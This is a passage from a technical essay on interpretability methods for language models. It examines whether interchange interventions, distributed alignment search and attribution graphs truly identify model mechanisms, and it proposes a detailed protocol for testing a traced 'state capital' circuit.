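The neuron h1 has no connection to the output, and h2 is connected but is always 0. The obvious account is that h3 carries x. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, copying h3 from the source changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should.

Now suppose we swap h1 + h2 and leave h1 − h2 and h3 unchanged. The sum is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, and the difference has to stay at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if h1 + h2 carried x. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But the swap uses a difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to activate h2, which is the same on every input. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected and h2 dormant, and they call the result an interpretability illusion.

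Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that changes a transformer's answer when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use it. It does this by combining a disconnected direction, which differs between two prompts but affects nothing later, with a dormant one, which can change the answer but is normally about the same on both prompts. "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that many MLP layers probably contain such directions, because an MLP has many more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so changes to the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

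To look for real cases, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. According to an earlier manual analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, and heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how often a swap changed the answer and how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

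| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever the main heads that use the signal can't read. Removing the disconnected part changes the effect little in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend looking for variables in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a token position must pass through it.

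### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion" and think these cases reflect how networks spread information over neurons.

In part of their reply, Wu and colleagues examine the practice of removing a direction's disconnected part and checking whether the effect survives. In the copying network, even h3 has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove this part from the h3 direction and repeat the swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The h3 direction therefore fails the check, even though Makelov and colleagues consider it correct.

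The figure of 1.8 depends on how we scale the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than before. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, although they expect it to make the loss larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swap produces the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. But the direction h1 + h2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. Without rescaling, h3 keeps 20% of its effect and h1 + h2 keeps 40%. The check therefore can't identify the suspicious direction in this network with either scaling, and Wu and colleagues' conclusion still holds after the correction.

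Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the copying network. If we rotate its hidden layer, the suspicious direction takes the place of h3. They argue that such a rotation is less reasonable in a transformer, because it would mix an MLP's activations with those of other components that do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% on the larger model Alpaca. The reduction in preference can mislead, because if a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers it to 50.25%, the preference has halved without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often carry the same signal, so one that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In this example, though,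 IIA is correctly near zero for the MLP direction and high, at 74.8%, for the residual-stream direction.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues object that this result supports only a trivial high-level model, which always returns the source's answer.

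The copying network still shows that a swap can have an IIA of 100% while acting through neurons that carry no signal on ordinary inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation vector, which requires no learning. The paper proves that if we split a vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. In the copying network, the rule is exact. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h1 + h2 adds 4 to the output, swapping h1 − h2 subtracts 4, and swapping h3 adds 4. These effects sum to 4, which is the effect of swapping all three neurons.

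If changing one part of a layer affects the output more than changing the whole layer, the other parts must counteract it. In the MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied, intervening on the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, while intervening on the whole layer raised it by 8%, so the rest of the layer would have to raise it by about 55%. One interpretation is that the MLP contains two pathways that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two parts that communicate.

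Swapping a single direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. On the benchmark CausalGym, the median DAS score is two to three times that of swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS, which rewards ever larger effects. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence for a direction. It doesn't prove that the direction is wrong either, since the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Comparing the two effects also doesn't reveal the problem in the copying network, where swapping h1 + h2 has the same effect as swapping everything.

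Attribution graphs avoid one source of the problem because transcoder features write directly to an MLP's output, after the compression that creates the disconnected directions. But the residual stream can have dormant directions too, and a dormant direction matters only when something pushes it to a value it doesn't normally take. Some experiments on graphs multiply a feature by 6 or by −80, which can do that. Copying a feature's value from another prompt is less likely to, though it may still create a combination of features that no prompt produces.

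A graph also includes intermediate steps, which we can check to detect the problem. When we swap h1 + h2 in the copying network, the output rises to 5 but h3 stays at 1, which contradicts the claim that h3 passes x to the output. IIA doesn't measure this mismatch because it scores only the output. The objection therefore weakens IIA as a standard for attribution graphs, but not the commuting condition, which covers every variable in the high-level model.

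### When several explanations pass

The copying network has two directions with an IIA of 100%, one along h3 and one along h1 + h2. Wu and colleagues compare the network to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. We can't choose between the directions by requiring everything outside the chosen one to be irrelevant, because both pass that test. If we keep either direction at its base value and swap everything else, the output stays at its base value of 1.

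Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and looked for explanations in two ways.

One way to explain a network is to start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. There are 56 limited-depth formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them and found 159 alignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

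The other way is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then interpret its neurons. One study found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Researchers use attribution graphs in the same order, tracing the graph first and then working out what it means.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments with perfect IIA rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer such alignments. A language model performs many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show it.

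Whether it matters that different accounts can pass the same test depends on what we want from an explanation. If we want to predict and control a network, any account that passes is good enough for the interventions we tested. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If we want to know the one algorithm that the network runs, a perfect IIA doesn't show that we have found it. IIA can still rule out accounts, as it did with the switch model for the maximum network.

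Non-uniqueness is also a problem for the circuits themselves, and interchange interventions can help with it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data and automatically extracted 75 circuits from different bands and repeated runs.

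The circuits looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits from repeated runs on the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from the extraction method. The connections found for only one band also improved the circuit's accuracy on the other bands, by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. Under interchange interventions, the models' internal representations were interchangeable between bands. Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits implement the same computation.

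As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests did detect the difference. They leave open whether circuits made of features vary in the same way. But the result supports what we saw in the maximum network, where graphs differed between inputs although the rule was the same. Comparing the arrows in two graphs can't show whether the mechanism differs, and swapping values between the two prompts tests this more directly.

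*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a related argument about the transcoder behind a graph. Researchers count a transcoder as faithful if its outputs match the original model's. This tests behaviour, so two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the transcoder correspond to nothing in the model. The paper compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which scientists use to draw conclusions about another species by assuming that the two are similar.

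IIA also tests behaviour, because it compares outputs, but it compares them after changes inside the network. That is how it separated the switch model from the positive-part model. Some mechanisms will still agree on every swap anyone has tried, which limits what a pass shows. This isn't a reason to prefer a weaker test, since any account that fails a swap makes a false prediction, whether or not other accounts pass.

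### Does a graph have to come with a test?

Measuring IIA also requires an algorithm to compare the network with. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* observes that researchers currently have to write this algorithm before they study the model that is supposed to implement it. This limits the method to behaviours for which somebody can write one. Researchers like attribution graphs partly because they don't have to guess the algorithm first.

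Because IIA uses only the algorithm's output, the paper's method replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask for the colour of coconuts and label its four options X, C, P and A. The list is those four labels, and the rule is that after a swap the model should choose the label in the position that was correct on the source question. Training takes the expected answers from the model itself, so it doesn't require knowing the correct ones. On tasks from the benchmark *MIB*, the method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data.

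But a list and a rule specify less than an algorithm does. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the list could be the 50 state capitals and the rule could be to name the source's capital. Swapping the Texas features for California features would pass, and so would swapping the "say Austin" features for "say Sacramento" features. To tell these two kinds of features apart, we could use a source with a different question, such as the largest city in the state containing Oakland. Its state features stand for California, so the two-step account predicts that swapping them in will produce "Sacramento", whereas its final-answer features promote "Los Angeles". That prediction requires an account of the steps, and the graph provides a first version of one.

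This suggests using graphs to generate hypotheses and interventions to check them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the Dallas graph alone as a hypothesis about the path from input to output, which becomes a finding when the swap to California succeeds. On this view, a graph that later fails is still useful if it gave researchers something worth testing. Requiring every graph to pass an interchange test would also add to the large amount of human work each graph already takes.

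The opposing view is that anyone who presents a graph as an explanation is already making causal claims. Saying that Haiku works out the state and then looks up its capital implies that it would have named a different capital if it had worked out a different state. Every arrow in the graph also has a weight, which implies an effect of a particular size. Calling the graph a hypothesis in the methods section doesn't change what readers will conclude from the explanation, or the decisions they may base on it.

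The two views are partly compatible because they apply to different uses of a graph. A researcher who traces a hundred graphs to decide what to study next doesn't need to test them all. But anyone who publishes one of them as an account of how the model works should report a test of that account. The work involved is a weaker reason to skip the test than it used to be, since Birardi and Paulo ran 2,450 swaps with automatically grouped features.

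An interchange test needs variables that can take other values, but the Dallas graph contains the specific values Dallas, Texas and Austin, so a researcher has to generalize it to "city, then state, then capital" before running the test. The graph for 36 + 59 also has to be generalized, since it doesn't show which digit should replace the 5. IIA therefore scores the graph together with the researcher's generalization of it. If the swap fails, the graph may be wrong about the original prompt, or it may be right about that prompt and the researcher extended it to prompts that the model handles differently.

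## What experiments would let a traced circuit meet the standard?

A traced circuit would meet the standard if researchers rewrote its graph as a high-level model of a family of prompts, copied internal values from one prompt to another, and found that the language model's answers changed as the high-level model predicts. They would have to choose the prompts, the features and the scoring rule before seeing results. Most of the software for this already exists, but nobody seems to have published the complete test for an attribution graph. The capital-city prompt makes a good first case because the hypothesis is simple and predicts a specific answer for every swap.

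### From one graph to a family of prompts

To test the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" on other prompts, we replace its particular values with variables:

- City = the city that the prompt names
- State = the state that contains City
- Question = "capital" or "largest city", depending on the prompt's wording
- Answer = the city in State that Question asks for

The main test keeps Question at "capital" and varies only City.

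We then need 20 states with one test city each, such as Dallas for Texas and Oakland for California. The language model should name each state's capital correctly without any intervention. Li and colleagues also keep only the inputs that their model gets right, so that the model's mistakes don't count against a hypothesis. We would choose states whose capital isn't their largest city, and test cities that are neither the capital nor the largest city, so that we can tell features for a state from features for an answer. Single-token city names would give every prompt the same length.

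The first requirement narrows the claim. It would probably exclude Nevada, Maine and the other states whose capitals Gemma 2 2B rarely produced, so a good score would not show how the model handles facts it rarely recalls.

The other 30 states are for development. Researchers can try out rules and layers on them as often as they like, as long as they stop before the first swap between test states.

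### Choosing features by a rule

An alignment assigns the same group of features to State for every pair of prompts. The Dallas graph can't supply the whole group, because its Texas features are inactive on a prompt about Oakland. The group has to contain the features for all 20 states, including Texas and California. Copying the group's activations from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt then turns the Texas features off and the California features on at once.

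To choose features for the group, we could run ten selection prompts per state, asking both questions about five cities that don't appear in the test. We would include a feature if it is active at the city's name on at least eight of the ten prompts for one state and on at most 5% of the prompts for other states. Asking both questions excludes features that represent the answer, because a "say Austin" feature should be active on only about half of the Texas prompts. The rule would also exclude a feature for southern states in general. If the model relies on such features, the score will fall, which is the right result because the hypothesis has no variable for regions.

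Several groups have already chosen features by rules like this. Birardi and Paulo set their thresholds on a few pilot graphs and kept them fixed for 44,596 runs. Moving any one of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the labels of at most 1.5% of features, although they didn't measure the effect on swaps. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies why reasoning models write words such as "wait" and "hmm". It selects every feature with one of four such words among the ten it promotes most, a total of 4,812 out of about 229,000 features. Removing them made "wait" much rarer and responses shorter, while removing random features had a much smaller effect.

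Another option is to count how often a feature recurs across graphs. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 2026) study chatbots that store facts from past conversations. They made 200 graphs for each of three operations (extracting a fact, deciding whether to store it, and answering from the store) and for each operation kept the 50 to 200 features that recurred most. They chose the features on 70% of the prompts and tested them on the other 30%.

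### Copying values at their natural size

For each pair of prompts, we run the model on the source and record the activations of the State group at the city's name. We then run it on the base and change the output of each MLP layer at the same position:

m_new = MLP(x) + Σ_{i in S} (z_i(s) − z_i(x)) · d_i

Here x is the layer's input during the patched run, S is the part of the State group in that layer, and d_i is feature i's decoder vector. Feature i's activation is z_i(s) on the source prompt and would be z_i(x) in the patched run without the change. The change makes each feature in S contribute exactly what it contributes on the source prompt, and the rest of the model runs normally.

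*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) reproduced the Texas-to-California swap on Gemma 2 2B by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. Our test would instead set the Texas features to zero and the California features to their values on the Oakland prompt.

Hanna and colleagues also limited their change to layers 16 to 21. With per-layer transcoders, we don't need a range, because each feature writes to only one MLP output. Researchers who use a cross-layer transcoder would have to choose a range using the development states and keep it fixed, to avoid counting part of a feature's effect twice.

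Natural-size swaps may well fail where stronger ones succeeded. Birardi and Paulo report results for each group of features at a fixed strength of 20:

| Features swapped | Pairs that gave the new capital |
|---|---|
| City only | 8.3% |
| State only | 24.1% |
| Capital only | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| All three | 31.5% |

Their overall figure of 72.8% was higher because they searched over combinations and strengths. The 24.1% for state features is the closest published number to what our test would measure, but it isn't a forecast, because a strength of 20 was sometimes far too high. When they swapped Ohio for Oklahoma, the model produced a fragment of computer code at strength 20 and the right capital at strength 5.

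A second family of prompts would be useful in case prompts about states are unusually hard. Birardi and Paulo also tested prompts that ask for the author of the book in which a given character appears. Swapping only the features for the book made the model name the new book's author in 63.3% of 90 pairs.

### Scoring 380 pairs

Twenty prompts give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, excluding the 20 that pair a prompt with itself, because those swaps change nothing and always succeed. For the base "Dallas" and the source "Oakland", the two-step account predicts "Sacramento". Because the 20 capitals are all different, a swap that has no effect scores 0%, and so does one that only damages the model.

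The prediction should match the model's most likely next token. Birardi and Paulo also accepted the new answer later in the continuation, so one swap from Georges Seurat to Claude Monet counted as a success even though the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" dominated the continuation. Researchers should also list acceptable spellings in advance, since in some cases the script accepted only "Saint Paul" and counted "St. Paul" as a failure.

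Suppose 323 of the 380 swaps succeed, for an IIA of 85%. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 380) = 1.8 points, and the 95% margin about ±3.6 points. But each prompt is the source in 19 pairs and the base in another 19, so the pairs are not independent. In Birardi and Paulo's grid of 50 states, success depended heavily on which state's features they put in.

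In the extreme case, success would depend only on the source state, with 17 states always working and 3 never working. The score would still be 85%, but with 20 independent observations instead of 380, its margin of error would be about ±16 points. The true margin lies somewhere between that and the margin for 380 independent pairs. Researchers can estimate it by resampling whole states instead of pairs.

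The margin also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Running all 380 pairs gives the exact IIA on those pairs. The score is uncertain only as an estimate for other states or cities, and then the number of states matters more than the number of pairs.

### What to compare the score with

An IIA of 85% is hard to interpret alone, so each pair should also go through three other swaps.

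The first uses random features. For each pair, we count the State group's features that are active on the two prompts, draw the same number at random from outside the group at the same layers and token position, and copy their source values in the same way. Mao and colleagues match random features this way and average over five draws. We expect a score near zero.

Another swap copies the whole residual stream at the city's name, starting at the first layer where the State group has a feature. Its success rate is a rough ceiling for swapping the State features alone. The same swap before the first layer would turn the base prompt into the source prompt and always succeed. By a later layer, attention has already copied some information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, so even a complete replacement at the city's name may fail. If the full swap succeeds on only 60% of pairs, 55% for the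 State features is a good result.

The last comparison is with DAS, which would learn a subspace of the residual stream at the same place from pairs of development states and then be tested on the same 380 test pairs. Its score would show whether a linear State variable exists there that the graph could capture.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| State features close to the ceiling, random features near 0% | The group carries the state, or something that stands in for it on these prompts |
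| State features low, DAS high | The model stores the state there, but the transcoder or the rule missed much of it |
| State features and DAS low, whole stream high | The information is there, but not as a separate linear variable. The model may store only the city |
| Everything low, including the whole stream | The model has already moved the information, or keeps a copy elsewhere |
| State features well above the whole stream | The swap may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use |

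When scores are intermediate, experimenters should check which pairs fail. If the failures cluster on certain source states, the account may hold for a smaller set of inputs.

Features that represent the capital would also pass the main test. To rule out such features, we can repeat the 380 swaps with source prompts that ask for the state's largest city.

Copying in the group also shouldn't change answers that don't depend on the state. If the task in the base prompt is to give the first letter of "Dallas", the answer should stay "D" after we copy in the State features from the Oakland prompt. If it becomes "O", the group also carries the name of the city.

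### Two variables, then single paths

The next test takes State from one source and Question from another. The Question features would come from a similar rule, applied at the word "capital" and wherever the graph shows those features acting. Take these three prompts:

- The base asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas (Austin).
- The source for State asks for the capital of the state containing Oakland (Sacramento).
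- The source for Question asks for the largest city in the state containing Tacoma (Seattle).

If we copy in both variables, the high-level model predicts "Los Angeles". None of the three prompts has that answer, so the swap can't succeed by transferring a finished answer. The transformer has to combine the two values as hypothesized. With 20 test states, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such combinations, and researchers could test a random sample.

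Path tests check the arrows in the high-level model. In the two-step account, City affects the answer only through State. If that is right, the answer should stay "Austin" when we copy all the city features from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt while holding the State group at its Dallas values. But the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the swap might change the answer. If the answer often changes to "Sacramento", the high-level model needs an arrow from City to Answer.

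We can test the second step in the same way. We copy in California for State but hold the features that promote particular capitals at their values from the Dallas run. If the state acts through those features, as the graph shows, the answer should stay "Austin". If it becomes "Sacramento", the state reaches the output by a route missing from the graph. Hanna and Ameisen separated direct from indirect effects in their study of planning, but they did not use values that the model actually produces.

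### Attention frozen, then free

We run every swap twice, once with attention patterns frozen at their values from the unpatched base run and once with them free to change. This tests whether the graph holds for the real model or only when attention patterns are fixed.

If the swaps succeed in both conditions, changes in attention don't matter much for this family, and the frozen graph is a reasonable description. If they succeed only with frozen attention, the graph is right about the simplified model, but in the real model the new state changes attention in a way that undoes the swap. If they succeed only with free attention, the model has to change where it attends to use the new state. The two-step account could still be true, but the graph would be missing one of the steps that carry it out.

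Birardi and Paulo suspect that some of their swaps failed because attention was free to change in the swaps but frozen in the graphs that supplied the features. Running the same pairs with attention free and with it frozen would show how many swaps failed for this reason.

For some prompts, attention is the main thing to explain. An example is "Alice lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Oakland. The capital of the state where Bob lives is". The model has to find the right city before it can find the state. If we copy the features for "Alice" into the second mention of Bob, the answer should change from "Sacramento" to "Austin". If we also freeze attention, the answer should stay "Sacramento", because the model can't attend to a different city.

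To pass such a test, a graph needs a variable for where the model attends and a rule for computing it. Kamath and colleagues' method for tracing attention could suggest the rule, but researchers would have to use swaps to check it on other prompts, as they would for State.

### Errors from the base, then from the source

The transcoder's reconstruction errors may also contain information about the state. The main test starts with the errors from the base run and updates them as the real MLPs respond to the swap. A second run also copies the error vectors from the source, at the same token and layers. A third copies the errors but not the features.

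In the maximum network, suppose again that a transcoder feature captures 90% of D. Let (2, 4) be the base and (5, 3) the source. D is 0 on the base and 2 on the source, where the feature writes 1.8 and the error is 0.2. If the source's value of D replaces the base's, the positive-part model predicts an output of 4 + 2 = 6.

| What we copy | Output |
|---|---|
| The feature | 5.8 |
| The feature and the error | 6 |
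| The error | 4.2 |

In this case, the feature carries nearly all of the effect and the error carries little. In a language model, the State features might produce the new capital in 40% of pairs, and in 85% when we copy the errors as well. Much of the information needed for the swap would then be in activity that the graph doesn't explain. We couldn't count the 85% in favour of the graph, because the errors may include the city's identity or anything else that the transcoder failed to capture. If the errors alone often produced the new capital, the graph's account of this step would be seriously incomplete, even if its features were readable.

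### Larger families and valid error bounds

The 380 pairs use one city and one wording per state. Five cities and four wordings for each of the 20 states would give 400 prompts and 152,000 ordered pairs between different states, so researchers would have to sample. If they draw pairs at random from this fixed list, the draws are independent even though the pairs share prompts, and Asiaee's statistical tools apply directly. The result describes the average over the 152,000 pairs, and any generalisation to other states is still based on only 20 states.

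The simplest of Asiaee's intervals is wide because its width depends only on the number of runs. A second kind uses an imaginary gambler for every possible value of the true score, who bets against that value as results come in. The interval excludes a value once its gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20. This gives 95% confidence however often researchers check the results, and the interval narrows quickly when most runs agree. For one circuit in GPT-2 small, this method took 102 runs to confirm that the circuit restored at least 90% of the model's behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simpler interval.

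Researchers may also want to look for failures on purpose. Suppose 10% of the pairs involve small states, and swaps fail on all of those pairs and succeed on the rest, so the true IIA is 90%. If a researcher notices the pattern, they might spend 30% of the runs on small states and draw the rest at random from the whole family. Small states then make up 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 37% of the runs, and the plain average falls to 63%.

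Asiaee's method corrects for this by weighting each run by its kind's share of the family divided by that kind's share of the sample. Runs on small states get a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 and the others get 0.90/0.63 = 1.43, which brings the average back to 90%. This kind of sampling is better for finding failures than for confirming a high score, and in one of Asiaee's experiments it roughly doubled the runs needed for confirmation, from 64 to 131.

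To compare the State features with DAS, researchers should run both on the same pairs and analyse the differences. Asiaee compared two ways of compressing a small image classifier and found a difference of 3.3 points. The simpler interval had a margin of 6.7 points and included zero, while the betting interval had a margin of 1.6 points and excluded it.

Trying several options on the test pairs also raises the chance of a false positive, so someone who tests five groups of features and reports the best should hold each to a 1% error rate instead of 5%. Choosing the best group separately for each pair is worse, because the result no longer describes any single hypothesis. Asiaee adds that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure.

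### Tools that exist and steps that remain

The open-source library that Hanna and colleagues describe, *circuit-tracer*, already supports much of what these experiments require. It builds the graph for a prompt, then lets researchers set a feature's value at a chosen layer and token position. For a natural-size swap, they would record the feature values on the source prompt and pass them to the base run. The library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching. It now lists transcoders for several families of open models, including GPT-OSS 20B and versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters.

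Researchers can also train their own dictionary to test whether a result depends on one particular transcoder. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Their interface lets users group features and intervene on a whole group, but it still freezes attention when it builds graphs.

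No tool yet turns many attribution graphs into one high-level model. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine circuits for individual inputs into a coherent mechanism for a task. Counting recurring features produces a list of candidates, but researchers still have to write the variables and rules themselves, as we did for State and Question.

Mao and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to a natural-size swap. They found a cluster of late-layer features that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model uses when it answers from stored facts, and copied the activations of the top ten features between unrelated examples. The most likely next token changed in 110 of 200 cases, and it never changed when they copied matched control features.

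But the model never switched to the answer from the other example. The experiment would have an IIA of 0% as a test of whether these features hold the answer, even though the features clearly matter. Mao and colleagues concluded that the features carry a context-dependent state instead of the answer. They had no high-level model that predicted the new output, so the experiment could rule out the first hypothesis but couldn't confirm their alternative.

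| Step | Closest published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature groups from a fixed rule | Birardi and Paulo | One group for all pairs, not the best for each |
| Source values at natural size | Mao and colleagues | A predicted answer for each swap |
| IIA on held-out pairs | Mao and colleagues, who held out 30% of prompts | Swaps, since they used held-out prompts to remove or amplify features |
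| Two variables from two sources | None for traced circuits | The whole test |
| Single paths | Hanna and Ameisen, on planning | Values copied from another prompt |
| Attention frozen and free | Each condition separately, in different studies | Both on the same pairs |
| Errors from the source | None for traced circuits | The whole test |
| DAS on the same pairs | *MIB*, for sparse autoencoder features | Features from a traced circuit |

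None of the missing steps needs much computing power on a small model. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU to build and group the graph for one state, so 20 states would take five to eight hours. Testing the State features and five random draws, each with two treatments of errors and two of attention, takes 24 conditions. The whole-stream swap and DAS add four, and copying the errors alone adds two. At 380 pairs each, the 30 conditions come to 11,400 runs, about a quarter as many as Birardi and Paulo have already done.
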